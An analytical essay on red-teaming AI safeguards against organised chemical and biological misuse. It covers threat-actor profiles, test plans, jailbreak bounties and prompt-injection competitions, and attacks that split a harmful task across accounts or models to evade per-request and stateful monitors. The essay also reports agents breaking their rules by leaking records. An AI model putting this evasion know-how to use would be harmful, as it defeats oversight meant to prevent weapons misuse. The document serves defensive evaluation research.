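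It would be useful to add STIX roles to a group's profile, because Zhang's C3 tier specifies that members have defined roles but not which ones. In STIX terms, a group might have a sponsor who pays, a director who sets goals, someone who runs the infrastructure and several agents who carry out attacks. Testers need to know the roles because a group whose only specialist is its malware author behaves differently from one whose only specialist is a chemist.

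### Four worked profiles

The profiles below apply Zhang's tiers to attackers who want a hosted model's help with a chemical or biological weapon. The figures are illustrative. Which of these attackers a developer should defend against is a separate question. The last two rows are additions to the taxonomy.

| | Lone novice | Specialised cell | State-backed institution | Poor group of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
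| Technical sophistication | S1: uses an ordinary chat app | S3: builds tools around several models | S4: retrains open-weight models | S1: uses an ordinary chat app |
| Domain knowledge | P1: none | P4: two members can fix problems in the laboratory unaided | P5: leading specialists on staff | P4: all have years of practical experience |
| Organisation | C1: one person | C3: 15 people with fixed roles | C5: 300 staff | C2: six former colleagues |
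| Infrastructure | I1: a laptop and public resources | I2: a member's access to an employer's laboratory | I4: its own large facilities | I1: laptops and public resources |
| Money | F2: just under $30,000 | F3: $500,000 | F5: $50 million | F1: $800 |
| Time | T3: three weeks | T4: four months | T5: three years | T5: one year |
| Jailbreaking skill | Copies public jailbreaks | One specialist | A full-time team | Copies public jailbreaks |
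| Accounts | 1 | 50 | Thousands | 6 |

The values for the novice's knowledge, money and time come from the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. That safety case would be easier to compare with others if it also specified the novice's other attributes.

Jailbreaking skill needs its own row because the technical tiers mostly measure engineering. Zhang suggests jailbreak prompts as a test for an S1 attacker, and reserves the higher tiers for people who can host, extend or retrain models. But the red-teamer in the study by Timm and colleagues only chose and combined known techniques, and still achieved a far higher share of universal jailbreaks than random assembly did. Someone that good at jailbreaking might never need to retrain a model, and a skilled machine-learning engineer might be poor at it.

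The taxonomy has no row for accounts because Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't ban anyone. Zhang designed it so that others could add rows, and these two seem the most useful to add for safeguard tests.

A single rank would hide differences between adversaries, as the poor group of experts shows most clearly. Zhang mentions a similar case, a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or infrastructure but deep knowledge and plenty of time. The six tier numbers for the group in the table add up to 14. A rich group of amateurs in a hurry, coded [S3, P1, C2, I2, F4, T2], also scores 14. The amateurs would have to ask the model about almost everything, and many of their questions would look suspicious. The experts might need help with only a few narrow problems, and their questions might resemble ordinary research, so a classifier that reliably catches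 the amateurs could miss the experts entirely.

Comparing profiles value by value also shows which test results carry over from one adversary to another. The state-backed institution matches or exceeds the specialised cell in every row, so safeguards that withstand the institution should generally withstand the cell too. The same reasoning doesn't work between the cell and the poor experts. The cell matches or exceeds the experts on everything except time, but the experts keep going for eight months after the cell has stopped. During those months, somebody may publish a new jailbreak, or the developer may release a model with weaker safeguards. A four-month test against the cell provides little evidence about either possibility.

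The profiles also help to find each attacker's weakest point, often where a safeguard does the most good. The poor experts can't easily replace six banned accounts on $800. The specialised cell can, but it depends on one jailbreaking specialist, so frequent patches would give that person a lot of work. Neither measure is likely to do more than slow the institution down. These are guesses from the profiles that a red team would have to check.

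### Past terrorists and present-day agents

The tiers for organisation assume that a group needs more people to do more work. Zhang argues that parallel workstreams and specialised labour are out of reach for one person or a small cluster, however skilled. That was reasonable for the 254 cases behind the tiers, the latest of which date from 2007, but it doesn't fit the cases AI companies now report. The hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations worked alone, and the cell in northern Yemen used copies of Claude as staff. By headcount the hacktivist is at C1, but a month-long campaign on that scale looks more like C3.

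Automated jailbreaking could widen the gap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated red-teaming system that at least matches the combined efforts of its hundreds of bug bounty participants. Anthropic compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers. An outside group would probably do worse with a similar system, because Anthropic knows its own classifiers and can't be banned from its own service. Bounty participants also aren't an organisation with shared plans and a common budget. Still, the result suggests that a small group with good automation could search for jailbreaks on a scale that used to require many people.

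One remedy is to split organisational capacity into two values: how many people the group has, and how many tasks it can run at once. Headcount would still matter for laboratory access and identity checks, and each extra member might talk to the police. The number of parallel tasks would depend more on money and technical skill. Zhang already makes a similar allowance for time, with separate tiers for attacks that take less than a day or less than a week, because AI may shorten preparation.

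Money may need the same treatment. The lower tiers reflect what terrorists paid for past attacks, most of which were simple, while a group with AI can turn money directly into more attempts. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they were allowed to process more text. Groups with $2,000 and $45,000 could get quite different results in a test of that kind, although both are at F2.

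The time tiers have weaknesses of their own. The terrorism data measure preparation before an attack, while Mandiant's figures measure how long intruders stay before someone detects them, which depends partly on how alert the victims are. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough proxies. The terrorism figures are also inconsistent. Zhang says that the middle half of cases took 20 to 95 days to plan, but the upper quartile listed alongside is 285 days. If that quartile is right, a quarter of the plots took more than nine months, and all of these fall into the open-ended top tier, T5. Testers who choose T5 should therefore write down a specific number of months.

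The taxonomy covers only capacity and leaves out how much an attacker minds getting caught. That matters for safeguards that work by deterrence. A student might stop after one warning, while a team abroad that works for its own government may not care if a developer reports it to the police. STIX has a vocabulary for motives that testers could borrow.

Nobody has yet shown that the taxonomy makes tests better. Zhang, who designed it, judged that it meets all thirteen conditions on a published list for good taxonomies, such as being concise and having categories that don't overlap. That doesn't show that different testers would assign the same codes, or that a model's results change when the assumed attacker moves up a tier.

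Both questions would take fairly little work to answer. Two people could separately code twenty of the published misuse cases and count how often they agree. Evaluators could then test one model against two profiles that differ in a single attribute, such as time, and see whether the longer test finds jailbreaks that the shorter one misses. If an attribute made no difference across several models, testers could drop it and focus on one that did.

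## Building a red team that can stand in for a group

Testers turn a threat actor profile into a test plan by using each of its values to set whom to recruit, how long they work, what they may spend or when they stop. The specialised cell from the worked profiles has 15 people (including two laboratory experts and one jailbreaking specialist), 50 accounts, $500,000 and four months. The plan below is one way to test a hosted model against that cell. The numbers are illustrative, and testers who know more about such groups should change them.

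| Part of the plan | For the specialised cell |
|---|---|
| Goals | Eight linked tasks towards one weapon, with harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous steps. The team sees five at the start and the other three once it reports a working technique |
| Roles | Two subject experts, a jailbreaking specialist, an engineer and a coordinator |
| Hours | 1,700 in total: five people working 20 hours a week for 17 weeks |
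| Queries | Up to 240,000: 50 accounts sending 40 a day for 120 days |
| Accounts | 50 at the start, with the developer's usual bans in force. Replacements come out of the budget |
| Money | $100,000 for accounts, model access and computing. The cell needs the rest for materials and laboratory work |
| Automated tools | Anything the team can buy, download or build, including other companies' models, but none of the developer's internal tools |
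| Sharing | Everyone logs each attempt in a common file and may reuse anyone's technique at once |
| Stopping | An outside expert accepts all eight answers, or the hours, queries or money run out. If the developer detects the team, the coordinator records the date and the test continues |

The goals come first because they determine which skills the team needs. Each answer feeds into the next task because a team can answer many unrelated questions, which are easy to grade, without getting closer to a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests giving testers the steps the assumed attacker already knows. Otherwise a team might fail at a step where the real group would never have needed the model. The cell's experts know most of the laboratory work, so the plan should supply that part and test the steps they don't know. Holding back three tasks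 shows whether a technique is reusable or only works on questions the team has already seen.

Only five of the 15 members need stand-ins. The others raise money, buy materials or work in the laboratory, and rarely use the model. The subject experts decide what to ask, phrase it as ordinary research and judge the answers. The jailbreaking specialist looks for a jailbreak, while the engineer automates it and manages the accounts. The coordinator assigns the work and decides when to drop an approach that isn't working.

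Leaving out the subject experts would save money but would probably weaken the test more than any other cut. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Without a chemist to catch some of those errors and ask again, the test would understate what the cell could get from the same jailbreak.

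Few employers can spare five specialists half-time for four months. The team could work the same 1,700 hours full-time in eight and a half weeks, but it would then face only half as many patches as the cell would, unless the developer patched the safeguards twice as often. Some events can't be sped up, such as a stranger publishing a new jailbreak in month three. Testers also spend their first hours learning the environment, and Zhang warns that a test with too little time for this may underestimate real attackers. A practice week before the timed test begins would help.

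The developer can also test whether teamwork matters by paying for five more testers with the same mix of skills. They get the same total hours, money and accounts as the team but work separately, and the evaluators pool their answers at the end. If the pooled answers complete as many tasks as the team did, most of the danger comes from headcount and skill, and developers could use separate testers, who are much easier to organise. None of the bounties and competitions described below made this comparison.

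The test continues after detection so that one run can measure both how soon the developer noticed the group and whether the group could still have finished with new accounts. The coordinator needs authority to stop the whole test if the model produces something too dangerous for the team to hold.

### Methods from cyber security

Security teams have written plans like this for decades. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should adopt security teams' methods. It relies on a literature review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the host organisation agree on goals and rules before the test.

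One of those methods is to imitate a particular adversary. The red team studies a real group's goals, resources and habits, then attacks as that group would. Anthropic has published useful material for imitating hackers who use AI. It extracted 13,873 actions from the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse and matched them to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. A red team could turn a set of related actions into a script and follow that script until the safeguards block it. The team should then be free to improvise within the group's skills and budget, because a real group would.

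The catalogue would do little to help a red team play a weapons cell, since it doesn't cover how a biologist might disguise a question. The published account of the rocket-building cell in northern Yemen is probably a better starting point. But one failed programme is weak evidence of how a chemical or biological cell would behave, so the subject experts would have to invent much of the script.

The other method is to write rules of engagement, an agreement that sets the scope, the assumed attacker and the legal limits of the test. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host choose the threat profiles and give good-faith testers legal protection, and that the red team stay within the agreed bounds and report weaknesses under the host's disclosure policy.

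Testing safeguards against an organised group requires a few extra rules, particularly about accounts. A real cell might buy accounts from a reseller who deals in stolen keys, or register with false papers, and a red team can do neither. The developer could instead sell the team replacement accounts at the going black-market price, after a realistic delay. A few of the developer's staff must know which accounts belong to the test, so that nobody reports the team to the police. The staff who monitor for misuse shouldn't know, or the detection date will be meaningless.

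### Advantages for the testers

At an assumed $150 an hour, the testers' time in this plan would cost $255,000, not including the price of accounts. Most real tests are shorter, and developers make up for the lost time by giving testers advantages an outside group would lack.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also supplied helpful-only models, which lack refusal training, and switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so testers could probe those that remained. The institute's team combined jailbreaking and biosecurity skills, as the planned cell would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded,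 so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The AI Security Institute confirms that this kind of access helped its evaluations.

Each advantage changes what the result means.

| Advantage | What it makes up for | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the defences | Weeks of probing from outside | A success may depend on facts the group could not discover |
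| A helpful-only model | Guesswork about what the model would say if it never refused | Testers learn early which answers are worth pursuing, while the group might find out only in the laboratory |
| Relaxed bans | Time lost on opening new accounts | The test no longer measures detection or the cost of accounts |
| Safeguards switched off one at a time | Uncertainty about which safeguard blocked a request | A way past each safeguard separately may not work against all of them together |
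| Safeguards frozen during the test | Techniques that stop working before anyone can study them | The test leaves out the developer's patches |

In general, when testers have an advantage over a real group, their failure is more reassuring and their success less alarming. If testers who know how the classifiers work can't get past them, an outside group with the same skill and time probably can't either. If those testers succeed, the outside group might still take much longer to find the same route, or never find it.

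Short tests that give the red team advantages are harder to interpret. If a briefed team fails after two weeks, the cell would still have had another 15 weeks, and nobody knows whether the briefing makes up for that time. Evaluators could roughly estimate how much time a briefing saves by running several pairs of similar teams and briefing only one team in each pair. If the briefed teams typically needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak and the others needed 120, the briefing saved about 80 hours against that model.

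The same advantage can matter a lot for one profile and hardly at all for another. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bounty programme in which Anthropic told participants which of their answers contained enough detail to count. They call this a conservative choice because a typical user lacks the expertise to judge. A novice would lack that expertise too, but the specialised cell has two experts who could judge many of the answers themselves.

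### What bounties and competitions have tested

The largest public tests have used crowds. Sharma and colleagues' bounty tested an early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar system to the public for a week (Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues then ran bounties on several successors, ending with one meant for everyday use.

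The company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much bigger competition, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in simulated workplaces, for example by disclosing a patient's records. A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), added the condition that the agent's final reply to its user must not reveal the attack.

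| Programme | People and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours over two months | 113 reports, none of which got all ten questions answered |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people who passed at least one question, about 3,700 hours | Four entrants got all eight questions answered, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Bounty on the 2026 classifiers | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | One attack got more than five of eight questions answered, and none got all eight |
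| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 successes across 44 scenarios, with every one of 22 models failing repeatedly |
| Follow-up competition, published in March 2026 | 464 people, 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes across 41 scenarios, with all 13 models vulnerable |

The first bounty had ten demanding questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unrestricted model's answer. When the graders required similar detail, the most successful participant got six of the questions answered across all of their reports. But the classifiers blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have deployed them in that form. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent from usage logs and participants' own reports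 of their time, and give a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

One report in that bounty did seem to get everything answered, by exploiting a bug that let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left it out of the count because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but, as Sinha and colleagues point out about red-teaming in general, an attacker wouldn't care which part failed. A test of the whole system should count the attack as a success and note that the developer could fix the bug.

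In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic notes that conditions were easier than in real life, because an automated grader showed entrants at once whether an answer was good enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Daily patches might have changed the result, although the specialised cell would have had another 16 weeks.

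The 2026 system blocked only 0.05% of real traffic, so it is far more practical than the one in the first bounty. It is less clear that it is harder to break than the version just before it. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the 2026 system in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 weaknesses on average, and about half of such tests would find one or none. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 system had the lowest rate of any they tested, but one discovery is too few to show an improvement over the previous version.

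The agent competitions provide less evidence about weapons. Most of their scenarios concern agents that leak data or take forbidden actions, and many of the attacks are prompt injections. Attack success rates in the follow-up ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those figures don't show how well either model would resist a chemist asking for help with a weapon. The earlier competition does provide good evidence about how far attackers can reuse each other's work.

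Bounties have since become routine. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers deployed systems and also aims to check whether monitoring detects the attacks. For biological weapons, Anthropic has built automated red-teaming that matches its bounty participants. If other developers can do the same, they will need crowds less for finding jailbreaks and could spend more on subject experts and coordinated teams.

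### Does a crowd resemble a group?

A crowd tries a wider variety of attacks than any team of five could. Participants in the first bounty tried role-play, encodings, images containing text, gradual escalation and splitting a task into innocent pieces. At the half-detail standard, four reports succeeded on even the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. So if all the participants had shared their answers, they would have had one for every question. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports but didn't combine reports from different people, so their headline result doesn't show this.

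The pooled result probably exaggerates the danger. In many of the best-scoring reports, entrants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had obtained very long answers that earned marks for their length. A subject expert would have discarded much of that material. But the same expert might have known which harmless-sounding question led to the missing step, and few entrants could have known that. Anthropic chose participants for their effort, skill and ethics, and asked about their experience with jailbreaking. The process didn't ensure that a participant who was good at jailbreaking knew any chemistry or worked with someone who did.

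Most people in a crowd also spend little time on the task. The first bounty's 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active participant, and the public challenge's hours come to about 11. In the plan above, each tester works 340 hours, and the five together work about as long as the whole crowd did on the 2026 system. Time per person matters because some attacks take a long time to find. The one serious weakness in the 2026 system took 30 hours, and an attack that got every question answered on an earlier version took 100. Some participants work much longer than the average, but many of a crowd's hours are still spent by separate people learning the same basics. A team can learn them once and pass unfinished work between members.

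Prizes also give entrants a reason not to share techniques. In the public challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The Gray Swan competition divided $171,800 across several leaderboards, with rewards for speed and for breaking a model first. An entrant who explains a half-finished technique to a rival may lose the money. Members of a real group have a reason to share, because they all want the same attack to work.

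Some people cooperate anyway. Anthropic's list of winners credits the universal jailbreak in the public challenge to a team of two, although the results count them as one jailbreaker. This one case doesn't show that pairs do better than individuals, but it means that other participants counted as one person in these programmes may also have been small teams.

A crowd can miss what specialists find, and the clearest sign of this is in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues (2026). Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on a predecessor system and found no jailbreak that got every question answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report how many experts there were or whether they worked together, so the gap could come from skill,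 tools or teamwork. Whatever the cause, a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that a funded group with a specialist would also fail to find one.

Evaluators can make crowd data more informative by replaying each discovered attack after the contest, as a group with a shared library of attacks would. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* did something close to this, running 4,700 selected successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most agents broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 tries per scenario. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. One template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash when the attacker swapped in a new request. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that scoring attackers separately greatly understates what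 they could do by sharing attacks.

He and Zharmagambetov released 95 attacks from the follow-up competition that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models. These may be only weak evidence that attacks rarely transfer, because they could simply be the ones that were safe to publish.

Organisers could also admit only teams that include a subject expert, and pay the inventor of a technique each time another team reuses it. Judges would have to decide when two techniques are the same, which could be contentious. But such a contest would resemble a group more closely than any of the five in the table.

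### What to publish

Readers need to know the plan for a test to interpret its result. Besides the profile, Zhang wants developers to decide in advance how hard the testers will try, and to explain how the test environment matches the attacker's assumed resources. The simplest way is to publish a table before the test, like the one for the cell, and later add a column for what actually happened. That column should record, for example, that the engineer left in week six or that the team used only 12 of its 50 accounts.

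The report on the test should also include:

- the model and safeguard versions, and every patch during the test
- each advantage, including who received it and when
- the testers' relevant experience, and the hours each of them worked
- the standard for a successful answer, and how often experts disagreed with the grader
- results for each person and for everyone's answers combined
- failed attempts, near misses and bugs outside the classifiers
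- when monitoring first flagged the team, and whether anyone connected its accounts
- the reason the test stopped

Working prompts and dangerous answers should stay private, although an outside auditor could check them.

Success rates also need a stated denominator. In the Gray Swan competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the average in the researchers' table is 12.7%, calculated per user session. The follow-up competition had almost the same success rate per attempt, 3.2%, but comparing that with the 12.7% could suggest that agents had become four times safer in a year. Even the per-attempt comparison is rough, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed.

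## Testing safeguards when the work is split across accounts and models

A classifier that judges one request at a time can get every decision right and still let a group finish a harmful task. Suppose the task needs four pieces of information, and thousands of students and engineers ask about each one every week. The classifier should allow all four requests, because blocking any of them would mostly hurt ordinary users. A test that scores each request alone would record four correct decisions, although the group now has all the information it needed. Testers therefore need to score the whole task, including whether the group finished it and what the developer had noticed by then.

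Experiments on splitting harmful tasks go back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which showed that the pieces can go to different models. Jones et al. gave the hard but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that rarely refuses. In one experiment, the goal was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced it alone, and Llama 2 70B did so in 2% of cases, but together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama handled both parts itself, it succeeded in only 3%, so the gain came from Claude's help, not from splitting the task.

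The gain depends on which weak model the attacker already has. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude. GPT-4 graded the code, so the exact figures are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 43%. Claude wrote ordinary code without the flaw, so a test of Claude alone would have found nothing wrong.

### A benchmark for split tasks

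Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions for this kind of attack in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*). Existing questions were unsuitable because strong models answered them directly, so an attacker had no reason to split them up. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking.

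The researchers made harder questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. The researchers kept the questions on which DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all gave the same answer, and treated that answer as correct.
3. They kept those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused.
4. They kept those that weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs.

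About 1% of the candidate questions passed, which left 50 on biology. The same process produced 15 on cyber security. The second step is the least reliable, since three models can give the same wrong answer.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was the attacker. It broke each biology question into smaller ones, sent those to a strong model and worked out a final answer from the replies. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

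| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Question split into parts, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting beat every jailbreak on three of the seven models. Its lead was largest on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly and resisted the jailbreaks best. If that pattern holds, splitting will become more attractive to attackers as models get better at resisting jailbreaks, and a red team that tries only jailbreaks will overestimate the safeguards. But GPT-5 answered only about half of the smaller questions, so many of them didn't look harmless.

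Splitting a question into more parts raised the score when the model refused the original but lowered it when the model would have answered anyway, so the gain comes from avoiding refusals. The gain also shrinks when the attacker starts with a better model. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answered 73% of the biology questions unaided. Help from GPT-5 added nothing, and help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Once a group can download a model that answers these questions, they no longer measure what a hosted model adds, so evaluators will have to replace them regularly.

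The researchers then tested whether a monitor could spot the attack. They report AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier that read one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

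Stateful monitoring, which judges a history of requests together, did better. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. Judging these as a set raised the AUC on split questions from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger model that is better at reasoning over long inputs.

The stateful monitor still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 90% or 99% of the harmful cases, only 12% to 19% of its flags were correct. The paper lists the remaining 81% to 88% as "FPR", which normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged. Here it means the share of flags that are wrong, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many innocent users would be flagged. The innocent users in this test also asked questions based on WMDP, so they resemble biology students more than the general public.

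All of these results assume that the developer can trace every request to a single user. Brown and colleagues (2025) concede that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts. They reply that new accounts take money and effort, that developers could adopt identity rules like those for banks, and that rotating may itself look unusual. They also note that Anthropic disrupted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign partly by banning accounts, but acknowledge that Anthropic did not say how the hackers spread their work across identities. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test any of them.

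### The same history, whole and in parts

In an abstract example, a harmful task has four parts, A, B, C and D, and a monitor flags any history that contains three of them. If a group requests the parts in alphabetical order, each from a different account, the monitor flags nothing unless at least three of the accounts are linked.

| What the developer can link | Histories the monitor judges | Outcome |
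|---|---|---|
| All four accounts | ABCD | The monitor flags the request for C, when the group has only A and B |
| Two pairs of accounts | AB and CD | No flag, and the group gets all four parts |
| Nothing | A, B, C and D separately | No flag, and the group gets all four parts |

The requests, their order and the monitor are the same in every row. The developer could instead flag any history with two parts, which would catch the group in the second row but still miss the one in the third. If 10,000 innocent people use the service for at least one part and 3% of them need two, the monitor would also flag those 300 people.

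A monitor's per-account detection rate can be badly misleading about how many campaigns it detects. Suppose evaluators test ten campaigns. Nine use a single account each, and the monitor misses all nine. The tenth uses 91 accounts, and the monitor catches every one. The monitor has detected 91% of the accounts but only 10% of the campaigns.

The error can also go in the other direction. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each of a group's 50 accounts, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95^50). An investigator who then looks for related accounts might find the whole group, but if the developer only bans the flagged accounts, the group loses two or three of its 50 on average.

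Better classifiers can't solve the problem in the third row. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two situations. In one, three strangers ask for A, B and C. In the other, the three accounts belong to a group that combines the answers somewhere the developer can't see. The developer's logs are identical in both cases, so any monitor that works only from the logs will treat the strangers and the group the same way.

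The developer can then stop the group only by blocking innocent people too. Blocking one part is enough, and the cheapest choice is the part that the fewest innocent people request. If there are n innocent requests for that part and the monitor blocks b of them on average, the lowest attack success rate it can reach is

s = 1 − b/n

To stop the group half the time, the developer has to block half of the innocent requests for that part. The formula assumes that the group makes one attempt and that nothing in the logs distinguishes its request from the innocent ones. For some steps towards a weapon, n may be small enough that the developer can block everyone, but it is probably too large for that in ordinary programming work.

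The logs can help when innocent users keep returning to the same accounts and the attacker's accounts are always new, because a monitor can then treat newness as a warning sign. In one calculation by Sun and colleagues, this stopped every attack on the first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same parts. But attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers learn from each request the service allows or blocks, while the developer never finds out whether a block was correct.

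### How well monitors have done

Monitors that read a whole conversation are good at detecting split tasks but often flag them at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the AI agent's first harmful commitment to the step that achieves the goal. The better monitors flagged about 95% of harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. But even the monitor with the best timing placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and most of the other flags came too early.

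A reviewer who opens a case flagged early may find only innocent preparation. For most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single AI model wrote all the conversations, so real ones may give different results. A large service also couldn't review 10% of its harmless traffic.

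In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack split across accounts. A weaker model directed GPT-5.2 agents that worked separately and never saw the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one conversation at a time almost always caught attackers who split the work within a single conversation, but caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time.

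Their own monitor scores each request and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
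| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts helped by only about ten percentage points, and both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic. On a real service, the ratio of harmless to harmful traffic would probably be far higher than 100 to 1. A monitor that interrupts 1.47% of harmless conversations would interrupt 14,700 a day on a service with a million. The figures for campaigns caught are generous, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and a real group would probably try again after a refusal.

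The researchers also had six red-teamers attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs and full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks too, because people reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. A group that shares techniques may therefore reveal that its accounts are connected.

Some monitors use no account information. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise requests that serve the same harmful goal, whoever sends them. The model caught more than 76% of harmful goals while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

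Four months later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of TwinGate and seven other practical monitors against a much harder comparison group. They took 91 programming tasks that models refuse and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code an attacker would need. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the main test tasks, TwinGate blocked nothing within those limits, and the best monitor that met them let through 97.6% of attacks.

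In that study, a monitor that tracked all traffic together and could identify exactly which piece of code each request would supply stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the lookalikes. A hypothetical monitor that could also identify who was sharing answers stopped every attack without blocking any innocent users. This suggests that, in these tests, understanding each request perfectly was of little use without knowing who shared the answers. However, the researchers built the lookalikes themselves, and nobody has published how common such requests are in real traffic.

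### An evaluation for split campaigns

The earlier plan for testing safeguards against a specialised cell fixed the number of accounts at 50 and the test length at 17 weeks. To find out why a safeguard fails, evaluators should also vary three conditions while keeping the tasks and background traffic the same.

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 1, 5 and 50 |
| Time between related requests | Minutes, days and weeks, with some gaps longer than the monitor's memory |
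| Links between accounts | Evaluators reveal every link; the developer uses its normal signals; no links |

These make 27 combinations. Running all of them live would cost almost $7 million, at $255,000 each for the testers' time alone. Evaluators could instead record one live campaign and replay the log 27 times, changing only the account labels, the times and the links. The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues (2026) both rely on replays. A replay can't show how people would react to a refusal, so live teams should repeat the two or three combinations that matter most.

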